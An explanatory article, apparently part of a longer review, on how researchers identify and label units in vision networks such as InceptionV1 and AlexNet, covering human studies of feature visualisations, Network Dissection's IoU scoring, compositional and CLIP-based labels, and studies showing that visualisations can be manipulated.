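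They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain 90×90-pixel square covering part of it. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. The participant had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Each person saw only one kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct |
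|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. That group beat chance because some parts of a photograph usually matter more than others. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the least varied patch.

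These results don't support the claim that optimised images show what causes a unit to activate better than photographs do. But the task may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. The blurred photographs showed exactly which region mattered, yet they helped no more than the other images. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers.

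The squares were also large, each covering about 16% of a 224×224 image. Suppose the photograph shows a bird in a hedge, and a viewer has correctly learned that the unit responds to leaves, not birds. If both squares fall on the hedge, the viewer still has to guess which patch of leaves matters more. A better test of the causal claim would use photographs that separate leaves from the things that usually appear with them, such as leaves on a bare table and a bird on a wire.

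According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the 174-person study whose results favoured MACO's pictures of output classes followed the 2021 paradigm. Participants found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than two convolutional networks.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph task again to compare nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

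People scored about 80% on every network when they had photographs as references. No newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and people scored slightly lower on the most modern designs. Photographs helped more than optimised images for every network.

For optimised images, the comparison may be a little unfair to the newer networks, because researchers had developed the method mainly on InceptionV1. The team adjusted only the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples produced more helpful pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs still helped far more. This fits the idea that adversarial noise spoils the pictures.

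The team then made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing less extreme test photographs. The mildest version used photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. In a collection as large as ImageNet's training set, about 12,800 images would activate the unit more strongly than these. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and even a small move away from the extremes brought it close to chance when they were optimised images. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

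This is probably the most damaging result for the pictures. It suggests that a viewer who can tell a fern from a teapot might fail to tell a street with a hedge in the background from a street without one. The researchers considered whether the test was unfair because milder activations might reflect a different kind of response. They found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. But a smooth distribution can still include responses to different things. The AlexNet unit that looked like a monarch butterfly detector responded to monarchs at its very highest activations and mostly to other things at lower ones.

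### Replacing the viewers with a similarity score

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are. Let E⁺ be the references that strongly activate a unit and E⁻ those that activate it weakly. For a test photograph q, the program calculates

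Δ(q) = average similarity of q to E⁺ − average similarity of q to E⁻

It does this for the photograph that activates the unit strongly, q⁺, and for the one that activates it weakly, q⁻. The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to human results for 5% of the units. Averaging p over 20 pairs of photographs gives the Machine Interpretability Score.

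The score's correlation with human accuracy across units was 0.80. Because the human results were noisy, even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers also picked new units that the score ranked as very easy or very hard, then tested 236 people on them. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 had the highest average score, so conclusions about how readable its units are may not carry over to other networks. The averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. In one network that the team trained, the average score peaked after the first pass through the training images and then declined. The team suggests that easily understood detectors for colours and simple shapes form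 first, and that more complex detectors later replace them.

A high score does not show that a unit detects a concept. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. A unit that responds to anything green could score well without distinguishing a hedge from a pool table. The references were also photographs, so the scores mostly measure how alike a unit's strongest dataset examples look and are weak evidence about optimised images.

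Other automated measures give partly different results on which networks are easiest to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes several that correlate above 0.74 with human judgements. By those measures, vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable. The finding that better classifiers are harder to interpret may depend on the measure.

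### Correct answers by elimination

A participant can choose correctly without understanding the unit. For example, if all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the test photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the answer, whatever the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. It repeated the task for two of the networks from 2023, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range. These images carried almost no information about what the unit responds to, yet people still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

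ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%, so ResNet-50 had seemed slightly easier to interpret. But the transformer scored about 26 points above its new baseline, and ResNet-50 about 23. The Machine Interpretability Score probably has the same weakness, because its formula raises the score when a photograph is unlike the weakly activating references.

Elimination probably inflated the 82% in the first experiment too, but it can't explain why photographs beat optimised images. Photographs still led by 73% to 64% when participants saw only one strongly activating reference, with no weakly activating ones to help them eliminate an answer.

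Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering features that sparse autoencoders found in the final layers of six vision transformers. The typical score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks, on a scale where 50 is chance. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored highest, ahead of four newer general-purpose models.

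People saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature responded, so the results don't show how much the picture contributed. People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicking and the second-lowest for how well descriptions matched the images.

In the favourable user study of VITAL, Görgün and colleagues asked people how well a picture of an inner unit matched photographs that strongly activate it. This does not measure how well people can predict the unit's responses to other images. A picture could closely match nine photographs of ferns, for example, and still leave a viewer unable to predict how the unit would respond to a lawn.

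### Altering a network to change its pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone can change the pictures activation maximisation produces for a unit without changing how the unit behaves on the images that matter. They call a visualisation method unreliable if this is possible.

Optimised images can be deceptive because the search that produces them starts from noise and ends with an image that still looks very unlike a photograph. A unit can therefore behave one way on photographs and another way during the search. For instance, it might respond to feathers in every photograph while its optimised images show doughnuts. Someone who looked only at the optimised images would wrongly call it a doughnut detector.

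The researchers altered InceptionV1 so that visualising any unit in its final layer produced the picture of some other unit. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units of one inner layer almost the same picture, with no change in accuracy. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) shows that the pictures can also be manipulated without changing the network's architecture, and offers a way to recover what the feature really responds to. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can also change which dataset examples activate a unit most, so photographs are not a complete safeguard.

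The possibility of forging these pictures matters a great deal to a regulator who receives a network from a company with something to hide, but much less for a network that nobody altered. Ordinary training rewards correct labels and does not reward misleading pictures. The fact that pictures can be forged is not evidence that a particular picture is false. Geirhos and colleagues largely accept this, and present their altered networks as a proof of concept.

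The demonstration shows that the pictures aren't necessarily accurate just because they come from the network itself. A picture reflects the unit's response to one unusual kind of input. Training does little to constrain how a network behaves at the extreme activations that optimised images reach, so a picture could, by accident, fail to match the unit's ordinary behaviour.

### Do optimised images and photographs activate the same units?

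Geirhos and colleagues looked for such a gap in an ordinary network, an unaltered InceptionV1. They reasoned that a good picture of a cat should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. They chose classes in the final layer because the right answer is known there.

At each layer, they measured how similar two sets of activations were by rank correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. They did this for pairs of photographs of the same class, pairs from different classes, and photographs paired with the optimised image for their class. They then rescaled the last of these:

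score = (S_picture − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

A score of 1 means that the picture is as similar to photographs of the class as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than a photograph of something else is. The score was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network, where a picture of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of pizza or aeroplanes do. It rose only in the last third.

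Missing background objects could explain a score below 1, but a score near 0 is hard to explain this way in layers that contain detectors for ears, eyes and fur. Photographs of cats often share sofas and carpets, which an optimised image is supposed to leave out. But they also share those body parts, and a picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate the units that detect them.

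However, this result is about pictures of whole classes. It doesn't show how the few layers below a foliage unit in mixed4b would process that unit's picture. The problem could be milder for mid-level units, because a picture optimised for a class passes through many more layers, which leaves more room for an unusual route. Confirming this would require running the same check on mid-level units.

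The starting point of the search also seems to matter. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports that networks process the pictures much more like natural images when the search starts from a photograph instead of noise. A photograph of a garden, altered to activate a unit more strongly, might be a better guide to the unit than a picture of leaves generated from noise. But it would also include some of the surroundings that optimisation was meant to remove.

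### What the theorem assumes and proves

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a picture is guaranteed to reveal a unit's behaviour. They treat the unit as a function f that gives every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer sees the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and must predict f(x) for any other image x.

A viewer who knows only a unit's maximum and minimum activations, f_max and f_min, can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem shows that no method of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any such method, there is another possible unit with exactly the same pictures for which the prediction is at least that wrong on some image. This holds even if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. A second theorem shows that the pictures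 also don't guarantee that the viewer can tell whether an image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

A simplified example shows why. Let g be how green an image is and t how finely textured it is, each from 0 to 1. Consider two units:

unit A = 0.9g + 0.1t

unit B = 0.1g + 0.9t

Units A and B both reach their maximum of 1 on an image that is completely green and finely textured, and their minimum of 0 on one that is neither. Their pictures would be identical, and might well look like leaves. But smooth green cloth, with g = 1 and t = 0, activates A to 0.9 and B to only 0.1.

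The guarantee holds only under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant or is a straight line in a single input. A viewer who knows that the activation can change only very slowly from one image to another can at least tell whether it is nearer its maximum or its minimum.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that pictures of trained units are usually uninformative, and the experiments with viewers show that they aren't. It also gives no reason to prefer photographs, because if a unit could be any function, its responses to a thousand photographs wouldn't determine its response to the next one. Pictures and photographs are informative only because trained networks are fairly regular, and it takes experiments to find out how regular they are.

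The theorem also assumes that the viewer sees only one maximum and one minimum, but researchers can run other searches. Restricting the search to grey images would distinguish the two units above, because A could then reach only 0.1 while B could still reach 0.9. Searches like this can rule out particular mistakes, though they don't guarantee a correct interpretation.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had similarly cautioned in *Feature Visualization* that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding on its own. But in the occlusion experiment, people who saw a mixture of visualisations and dataset examples did no better than people who saw only one kind of image.

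### What a picture of leaves permits

Suppose the optimised image for a unit in mixed4b shows dense leaves on a plain background. This shows that at least one image of this kind strongly activates the unit. If the activation is as high as the best photographs produce, it also shows that the unit can respond this strongly without a branch, a bird or a patch of sky. The defenders are right that photographs alone often can't establish this. The experiments with viewers don't contradict it, because they tested what people could predict, not whether the optimised image was enough to activate the unit strongly.

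Even here, the whole image causes the unit's response, including fine patterns that a viewer may not notice. Claiming that the visible leaves are responsible would require more evidence. A researcher could test this by cutting leaves out of ordinary photographs, placing them on a grey background and measuring the response.

The picture also makes it reasonable to expect that leafy photographs will be among those that activate the unit most. But it isn't enough to conclude that the unit detects leaves, because it doesn't show what else activates the unit, how many leaves the unit misses, or what later layers do with its response.

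A researcher can test the name "leaves" by writing down which images should activate the unit before measuring anything. For example, a brown beech hedge should activate it and green cloth should not. If the cloth activates it strongly and the hedge does not, the name is wrong, even if the feature visualisation looks like leaves.

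## How is a unit identified and labelled as a plant detector?

The most direct way to name a unit is to show people the photographs that activate it most and ask what they have in common. This is practical for a few hundred units, but a large network has tens of thousands, so researchers have automated the work. They first used photographs in which people had already outlined and named the objects, and later used models that connect images and words. The label "plant" means something slightly different under each method.

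### Asking people to name a unit

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNet trained on objects with AlexNet trained on scenes. They used each unit's activations and measured receptive field to cut out the part of each photograph that activated it, and showed workers only these regions. For each unit, a worker looked at the 60 regions that activated it most strongly, named their common theme and marked any that did not fit. The worker then chose one of six types for the theme: colours and simple elements, textures and materials, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check for careless answers, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as misfits before they could submit.

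A unit's precision is the share of its image regions that fit the theme. If 51 of the 60 regions showed leaves, a unit labelled "leaves" would have a precision of 85%. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the researchers analysed types only for these. They gave grass as an example of the "region or surface" type, so their count of object detectors might leave out a unit for lawns.

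A vague label can score higher on precision of this kind than an informative one, because "greenery" will fit more of the 60 regions than "ferns". The score is also based only on a unit's strongest responses, which can be misleading, as they were for the AlexNet unit that seemed to detect monarch butterflies.

Optimised pictures appear to be a poorer source of names. Gale and colleagues showed people 100 such pictures for each unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the units. Shared colours and textures did not count, so a unit whose pictures consistently showed a leafy green texture could have failed.

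### Scoring units against outlined photographs

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with photographs that people had already labelled. Their dataset, Broden, combines about 60,000 images from five collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, scenes, object parts, materials, textures and colours. For objects, object parts and materials, people outlined the pixels that show the concept. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and a program assigned one of eleven colour names to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel in a hedge might be labelled both "plant" and "green".

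The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline a concept, and measures how well it does:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold T that 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the outlines by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of nearby values.
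4. Mark each pixel where the enlarged activation reaches T. These are the unit's active pixels.
5. Compare the active pixels with the outlines of every concept.

For unit k and concept c, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the set of active pixels in image x, and L_c(x) is the set of pixels that people labelled with the concept. The sums run over images before the division, so a perfect match in a single photograph has little effect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) writes the same score as the probability that the concept is present and the unit is active, divided by the probability that at least one of these is true.

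The unit takes the label with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for that concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. The procedure needs no training and no gradients, but it can only use concepts that Broden contains, so a unit that responded perfectly to moss would score poorly if nobody had outlined moss in the Broden images.

To check the labels, the researchers showed people 15 images for each unit with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on Places205, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. Both figures cover only the 194 units, out of 256, that had a human description raters considered valid.

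*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks down these results by type of concept. The raters did not know where each phrase came from. For object units in conv5, they accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human ones. For texture units, they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones. The automatic label "tree" therefore deserves more trust than a texture label such as "fibrous", although either could be the best available match for a foliage unit.

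Some disagreements arise because two descriptions fit the same patches. In the layer before conv5, people described one unit as detecting windows, while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered", and a grid of windowpanes fits both descriptions.

### The vegetation units in one layer

MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, has published the label and score of every conv5 unit in AlexNet trained on Places, at several steps of training. At the last listed step, 99 of the 256 units pass the cut-off, and their labels cover 61 concepts. Fourteen of the 99 have labels for vegetation.

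| Best label | Units that pass, with IoU | Units that fall short, with IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 (0.06), 75 (0.06), 94 (0.05), 249 (0.05), 95 (0.05), 123 (0.04) | 76 (0.03), 169 (0.02), 149 (0.01) |
| Grass | 16 (0.13), 122 (0.10), 103 (0.07), 92 (0.07), 196 (0.06) | 87 (0.03), 88 (0.03) |
| Plant | 114 (0.09), 35 (0.06) | 11 (0.04), 119 (0.03) |
| Flower | 43 (0.06) | None |

"Tree" has more passing units than any other concept. The highest score in the layer is 0.19, for a unit labelled "car". Unit 11's score rounds to 0.04 but is just below the cut-off, so the unit does not count as a plant detector.

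Each unit is scored separately on the four labels in the table and gets the label whose outlines best fit its active pixels. If a unit responds to all vegetation, active pixels that people labelled only "tree" lower its "plant" score. The two plant units may therefore be no better at detecting plants in the everyday sense than the six tree units.

Deeper networks have plant units with higher scores. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show two plant units from each of three networks trained on Places365. The best is in GoogLeNet, whose inception_4e layer corresponds to mixed4e.

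| Network | Layer and unit | IoU for "plant" |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | inception_4e, unit 56 | 0.139 |
| GoogLeNet | inception_4e, unit 714 | 0.105 |
| ResNet-152 | res5c, unit 264 | 0.126 |
| ResNet-152 | res5c, unit 766 | 0.092 |
| VGG-16 | conv5_3, unit 85 | 0.086 |
| VGG-16 | conv4_3, unit 336 | 0.068 |

These units come from a version of GoogLeNet trained to classify scenes. Their numbers do not correspond to the same units in the more familiar ImageNet version, because the two networks were trained separately.

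### What an IoU of 0.09 means

A score of 0.09 can still indicate a match, even though a perfect match would score 1. The threshold makes a score near 1 impossible for most concepts, because it lets a unit be active on only 0.5% of positions, while a concept may cover a much larger share of the pixels.

Let f be the share of pixels where the unit is active, c the share that the concept covers, and p the share of the active pixels that lie inside the concept. The overlap is then p·f, and

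IoU = p·f / (f + c − p·f)

Suppose that f is 0.5% and c is 5%. A unit that is never active outside the concept has p = 1, and its IoU is 0.005/0.05, or 0.10, the maximum for these values of f and c. A unit that is active at random has p = 0.05, and its IoU is about 0.005. A score of 0.09 would be close to the maximum and about 20 times the score expected by chance.

The same IoU means much less if the concept is rarer. The next table gives the p that each IoU implies when f is 0.5%.

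| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | p at IoU 0.04 | p at IoU 0.06 | p at IoU 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% | 17% | 25% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 28% | 41% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 62% | 91% |

This simplifies the actual scoring. Some of Broden's collections have no object outlines, so Network Dissection calculates the IoU for "plant" only on images with at least one object label. A unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in those images. If a foliage unit were active on 0.7% of those pixels, the highest possible score for a concept covering 5% of them would be 0.14 instead of 0.10.

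The formula depends only on the ratio of c to f, so one can compare plant units without knowing either number. GoogLeNet's unit 56 could not have scored 0.139 if plants covered more than about 7.2 times as many pixels as the unit did. If AlexNet's unit 114 was active as often as unit 56 on the scored images, its score of 0.09 means that at most about 68% of its active pixels were inside plant outlines. Under the same assumption, the limit for unit 35 is about 46%. Many of the remaining pixels may have shown trees or grass, which would count as errors here but not to someone looking for vegetation.

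The scoring also favours rare concepts over common ones, so Network Dissection can label a unit that responds to green as a grass detector. Suppose that all of the unit's active pixels are green and 40% of them show grass. If green covers 10% of all pixels and grass covers 2%, the unit's IoU is 0.05 for "green" and 0.087 for "grass", so it gets the "grass" label. In the AlexNet table, the only unit whose best label is "green" scores 0.03 and fails.

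Texture labels may also be too easy to assign. Broden has 47 textures with similar numbers of images, so each covers roughly 2% of the texture images. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels in those images passes the cut-off with just a fifth of its active pixels in one texture. This may partly explain why raters rejected so many texture labels.

### Is the cut-off too lenient?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that Network Dissection provides weak evidence for concept detectors. He calls the IoU cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and points out that Bau and colleagues do not justify it. The best examples they show reach an IoU of only about 0.30. In ResNet, only a small share of the units pass, and as many as 37 units have the label "airplane".

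His complaint about the low scores is partly mistaken. He treats an IoU of 0.04 as a match in 4% of cases, but because the ceiling is low, a unit with this score could have 42% of its active pixels inside a concept that covers 5% of the image area. The cut-off is also selective. When Bau and colleagues replaced the conv5 units with random combinations of them, the number of different concepts detected under the same cut-off fell by 80%.

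His criticism of the choice of 0.04 is stronger. Bau and colleagues reported in 2017 that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That is enough to compare networks, but not to decide whether a particular unit detects plants. Unit 123 passes as a tree detector and unit 11 fails as a plant detector, although both scores round to 0.04. It would be more informative to report each unit's IoU alongside the scores that a perfect unit and a random one would get for the same concept.

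Freiesleben also argues that a unit represents a concept only if removing or changing the unit affects how the network uses that concept. IoU cannot test this because it measures only where a unit is active. The test requires ablation, in which researchers set the unit to a fixed value and record what changes.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A high IoU does not guarantee that a unit would be useful for detecting plants in new photographs. The threshold causes most units to miss much of their concept. If plants cover 3% of the pixels and a unit is active on 0.5%, it misses at least five-sixths of the plant pixels, even with no false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more plant pixels but might also include many others, and Network Dissection does not measure how many.

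Gale and colleagues compared several ways to measure how selective a unit is for one class of images, using about 5,200 units from AlexNet's last three hidden layers.

| Measure | What it calculates | Highest value in a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 100 strongest images that belong to one class | 0.97 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity | (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other), where μ is the average activation | 0.94 |
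| Localist selectivity | Whether every image of a class activates the unit more than every other image does | No unit passed |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of a class that activates the unit more than any image from another class | 0.08 |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus the share of other images that pass, at the best threshold | 0.91 |

The measures often give conflicting results for the same unit. One unit had a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies, but its recall at perfect precision was only 0.08, meaning that at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs did. Another unit had a mean activation selectivity of 0.94, yet only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly belonged to a single class.

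The average can mislead because many units have zero activation for most images. Suppose a unit responds to one photograph of a fern and nothing else. Its average activation for every other class is zero, so its mean activation selectivity for ferns is 1, even though the unit doesn't respond to any other fern. Precision has the opposite weakness, because it is calculated from only the top images.

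Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus", because ImageNet has three classes of bus. Their test set had 300 buses among 100,000 photographs. These were the highest-scoring bus units in three networks:

| Network and training set | Unit | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the 100 strongest images | Average activation: buses / others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | inception_4e, 494 | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 / 22.8 |
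| GoogLeNet, Places365 | inception_4e, 824 | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 / 11.8 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | conv5_3, 320 | 0.15 | 53 | 157.6 / 15.2 |

None of the three reached the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. The evidence for unit 494's label is particularly weak. On average, images of buses activated it about three times as strongly as other images did, but none of the 100 images that activated it most showed a bus. Another unit in the same layer had a lower IoU, 0.08, but 58 of its top 100 images showed buses.

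The other two units still carry a lot of information about buses. Their top 100 photographs contain 27 and 53 buses, compared with an average of 0.3 in a random set of 100 test photographs. Some apparent false alarms may also contain buses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a mistake even if a bus fills half of it.

Gale and colleagues did not test any plant units, and the results for buses may not carry over to plants. Plant units would be harder to test this way because so many ImageNet photographs have vegetation in the background but are labelled as something else. A fair test would need photographs that someone had checked for plants, whatever the main object was.

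### Labels that combine concepts

A one-word label may cover only part of what activates a unit, even if the label scores well. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by joining Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A pixel matches "tree OR grass" if it has either label, and "water AND NOT blue" if it shows water of another colour. The program scores a formula by IoU, as it does a single concept.

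There are too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses beam search. It keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with every combination of an operator and another concept, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats the last two steps until the formulas reach a chosen length.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained on Places365. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general.

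Formulas could similarly correct a plant label. Suppose that a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels, with 40% of its active pixels on grass, 40% on trees and 20% on plants. If grass and trees each cover 2% of the images and plants cover 1%, the unit's IoU is 0.087 for both "grass" and "tree", 0.071 for "plant", and 0.10 for the formula "grass OR tree OR plant". The improvement is small, but the formula covers all of the unit's active pixels, while each single word leaves out at least 60% of them.

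A higher IoU is not enough to justify a longer formula. Allowing longer formulas gives the search more candidates to choose from, so the best score tends to rise even if the added concepts fit by accident. Testing the formula on photographs the search did not use would help to rule out an accidental fit.

The formulas also need interpretation. Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 88 described a meaningful combination, while 40 included unrelated concepts. Of the 88, 50 joined concepts with related names, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 joined things that look alike but have unrelated names. One formula combined cradles, buses and fire escapes, and they concluded that the unit detects vertical rails, which Broden does not label. The other 10 narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

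Later work found that beam search often misses the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that calculates the highest and lowest IoU each partial formula could lead to. It discards a formula if its highest possible IoU is below the IoU another is certain to reach, so the remaining formula must be the best among those the search allows. For units in three scene networks, beam search returned a different formula in 9% of cases for ResNet-18, 23% for AlexNet and 39% for DenseNet-161.

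The differences in score were small, with average IoU rising from 0.073 to 0.077 among the ResNet units for which the two searches disagreed. But a formula can be misleading even when its score is correct. For one unit, beam search produced "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no images of ball pits in dining rooms, so this condition is untested. The new search produced "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, for which there are supporting images.

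All these formulas describe only the top 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore divides a unit's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. A unit might respond most strongly to flowers, moderately to hedges and weakly to anything green. Network Dissection would label it "flower", while separate formulas could show all three responses.

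### Labels without outlines

Outlining objects by hand is slow and limits the labels to concepts chosen in advance. *CoSy* (2024) notes that both Network Dissection and compositional explanations need these outlines and apply mainly to convolutional units. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that a separate model can now draw the outlines, which allows new concepts but adds that model's mistakes.

Other methods need only images and words. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list, which can contain thousands, matches each of many photographs. It then chooses the word whose scores rise and fall most like the unit's activations. If a unit responds strongly to photographs that CLIP matches with "fern" and weakly to the others, it gets the label "fern". The method ignores where in a photograph the unit responds, so a unit that detects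 tree frogs could get the label "leaves" if the frogs nearly always sit on leaves.

A vision-language model, which takes images as input and writes text, needs no word list. It can describe the photographs that activate a unit most, much as the workers did in 2014, and it may make the same mistake of naming whatever is most prominent in them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether contrastive examples lead to better labels. Suppose a foliage unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a leafy branch. A useful contrast would be a similar photograph of a bird on a bare branch. If the unit doesn't respond to the second photograph, "bird" and "branch" are poor labels. The experiments cover units in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, features from sparse autoencoders, and medical images of skin.

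Linear Explanations, another method by Oikarinen and Weng, predicts how strongly a unit will respond instead of giving it a single name. It describes the unit's activation a on image x as a weighted sum:

a(x) ≈ Σ w_c · s_c(x), summed over a few concepts c

Here s_c(x) is an estimate of whether concept c is present, and w_c is its weight. A foliage unit might have a weight of 5 for ferns, 3 for hedges and 1 for green cloth. Unlike the label "plant", these weights predict that a hedge will activate the unit less than a fern, and that green cloth will activate it slightly.

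This seems to be an advantage in practice. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdworkers to compare five of the best methods for explaining units, and Linear Explanations performed best by a sizeable margin. The researchers also cut the estimated cost of the comparison from $108,000 to $720 without losing accuracy, which makes checking automatic labels with people much more practical.

### Testing a label with generated images

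*CoSy* provides an automatic test for labels written in ordinary language. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the label, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary images. If the label is good, the generated pictures should activate the unit more than the controls. One score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control image. A useless label would score about 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

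The test can catch a label that describes something incidental. If a unit responds to leaves but is labelled "bird", generated pictures of birds on plain backgrounds should score poorly. The test is worse at catching labels that are too narrow. Generated pictures of grass would strongly activate a unit that responds to anything green, so the label "grass" could get an AUC near 1. Adding pictures of green cloth and dry grass would expose the mistake, but someone has to think of them. The image model can also add details that the label does not mention, such as sky above a lawn.

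*LINE* (2026) uses generated images to find a unit's label. A language model proposes concepts, an image generator produces pictures of them, and the unit's responses guide the next proposals. The process needs no training and produces both a written label and pictures that illustrate it. *LINE* reports better results than earlier methods for labelling units in vision networks. It works less well in specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging, where language models and image generators may not cover the relevant concepts.

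The search can also find one thing that a polysemantic unit responds to and miss the others. Unit 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars. If an early proposal of "cat" scores well, the language model may refine the breed and fur colour without ever proposing a car. Similarly, a unit that responds to both foliage and an unrelated object could end up with a description that is accurate for the foliage but omits the object.

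## Which pixels set a detector off, and which decisions depend on it?

Suppose a photograph of a toucan in a tree strongly activates a foliage unit in mixed4b. We can ask which part of the photograph caused the response, and whether the response made the network more likely to classify the photograph as a toucan. Answering the first question doesn't answer the second, because even if the leaves caused the whole response, it might have no effect on later layers or might raise the score for another class.

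### Finding the pixels behind a response

The simplest method is to enlarge the unit's activation map, its 14×14 grid of responses, and lay it over the photograph. High values over the tree's crown suggest that the leaves caused the response. The map is coarse, since each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, and each response also depends on pixels outside that square. For example, a unit that responds to trees against the sky might peak at the edge of the crown, where both are in view.

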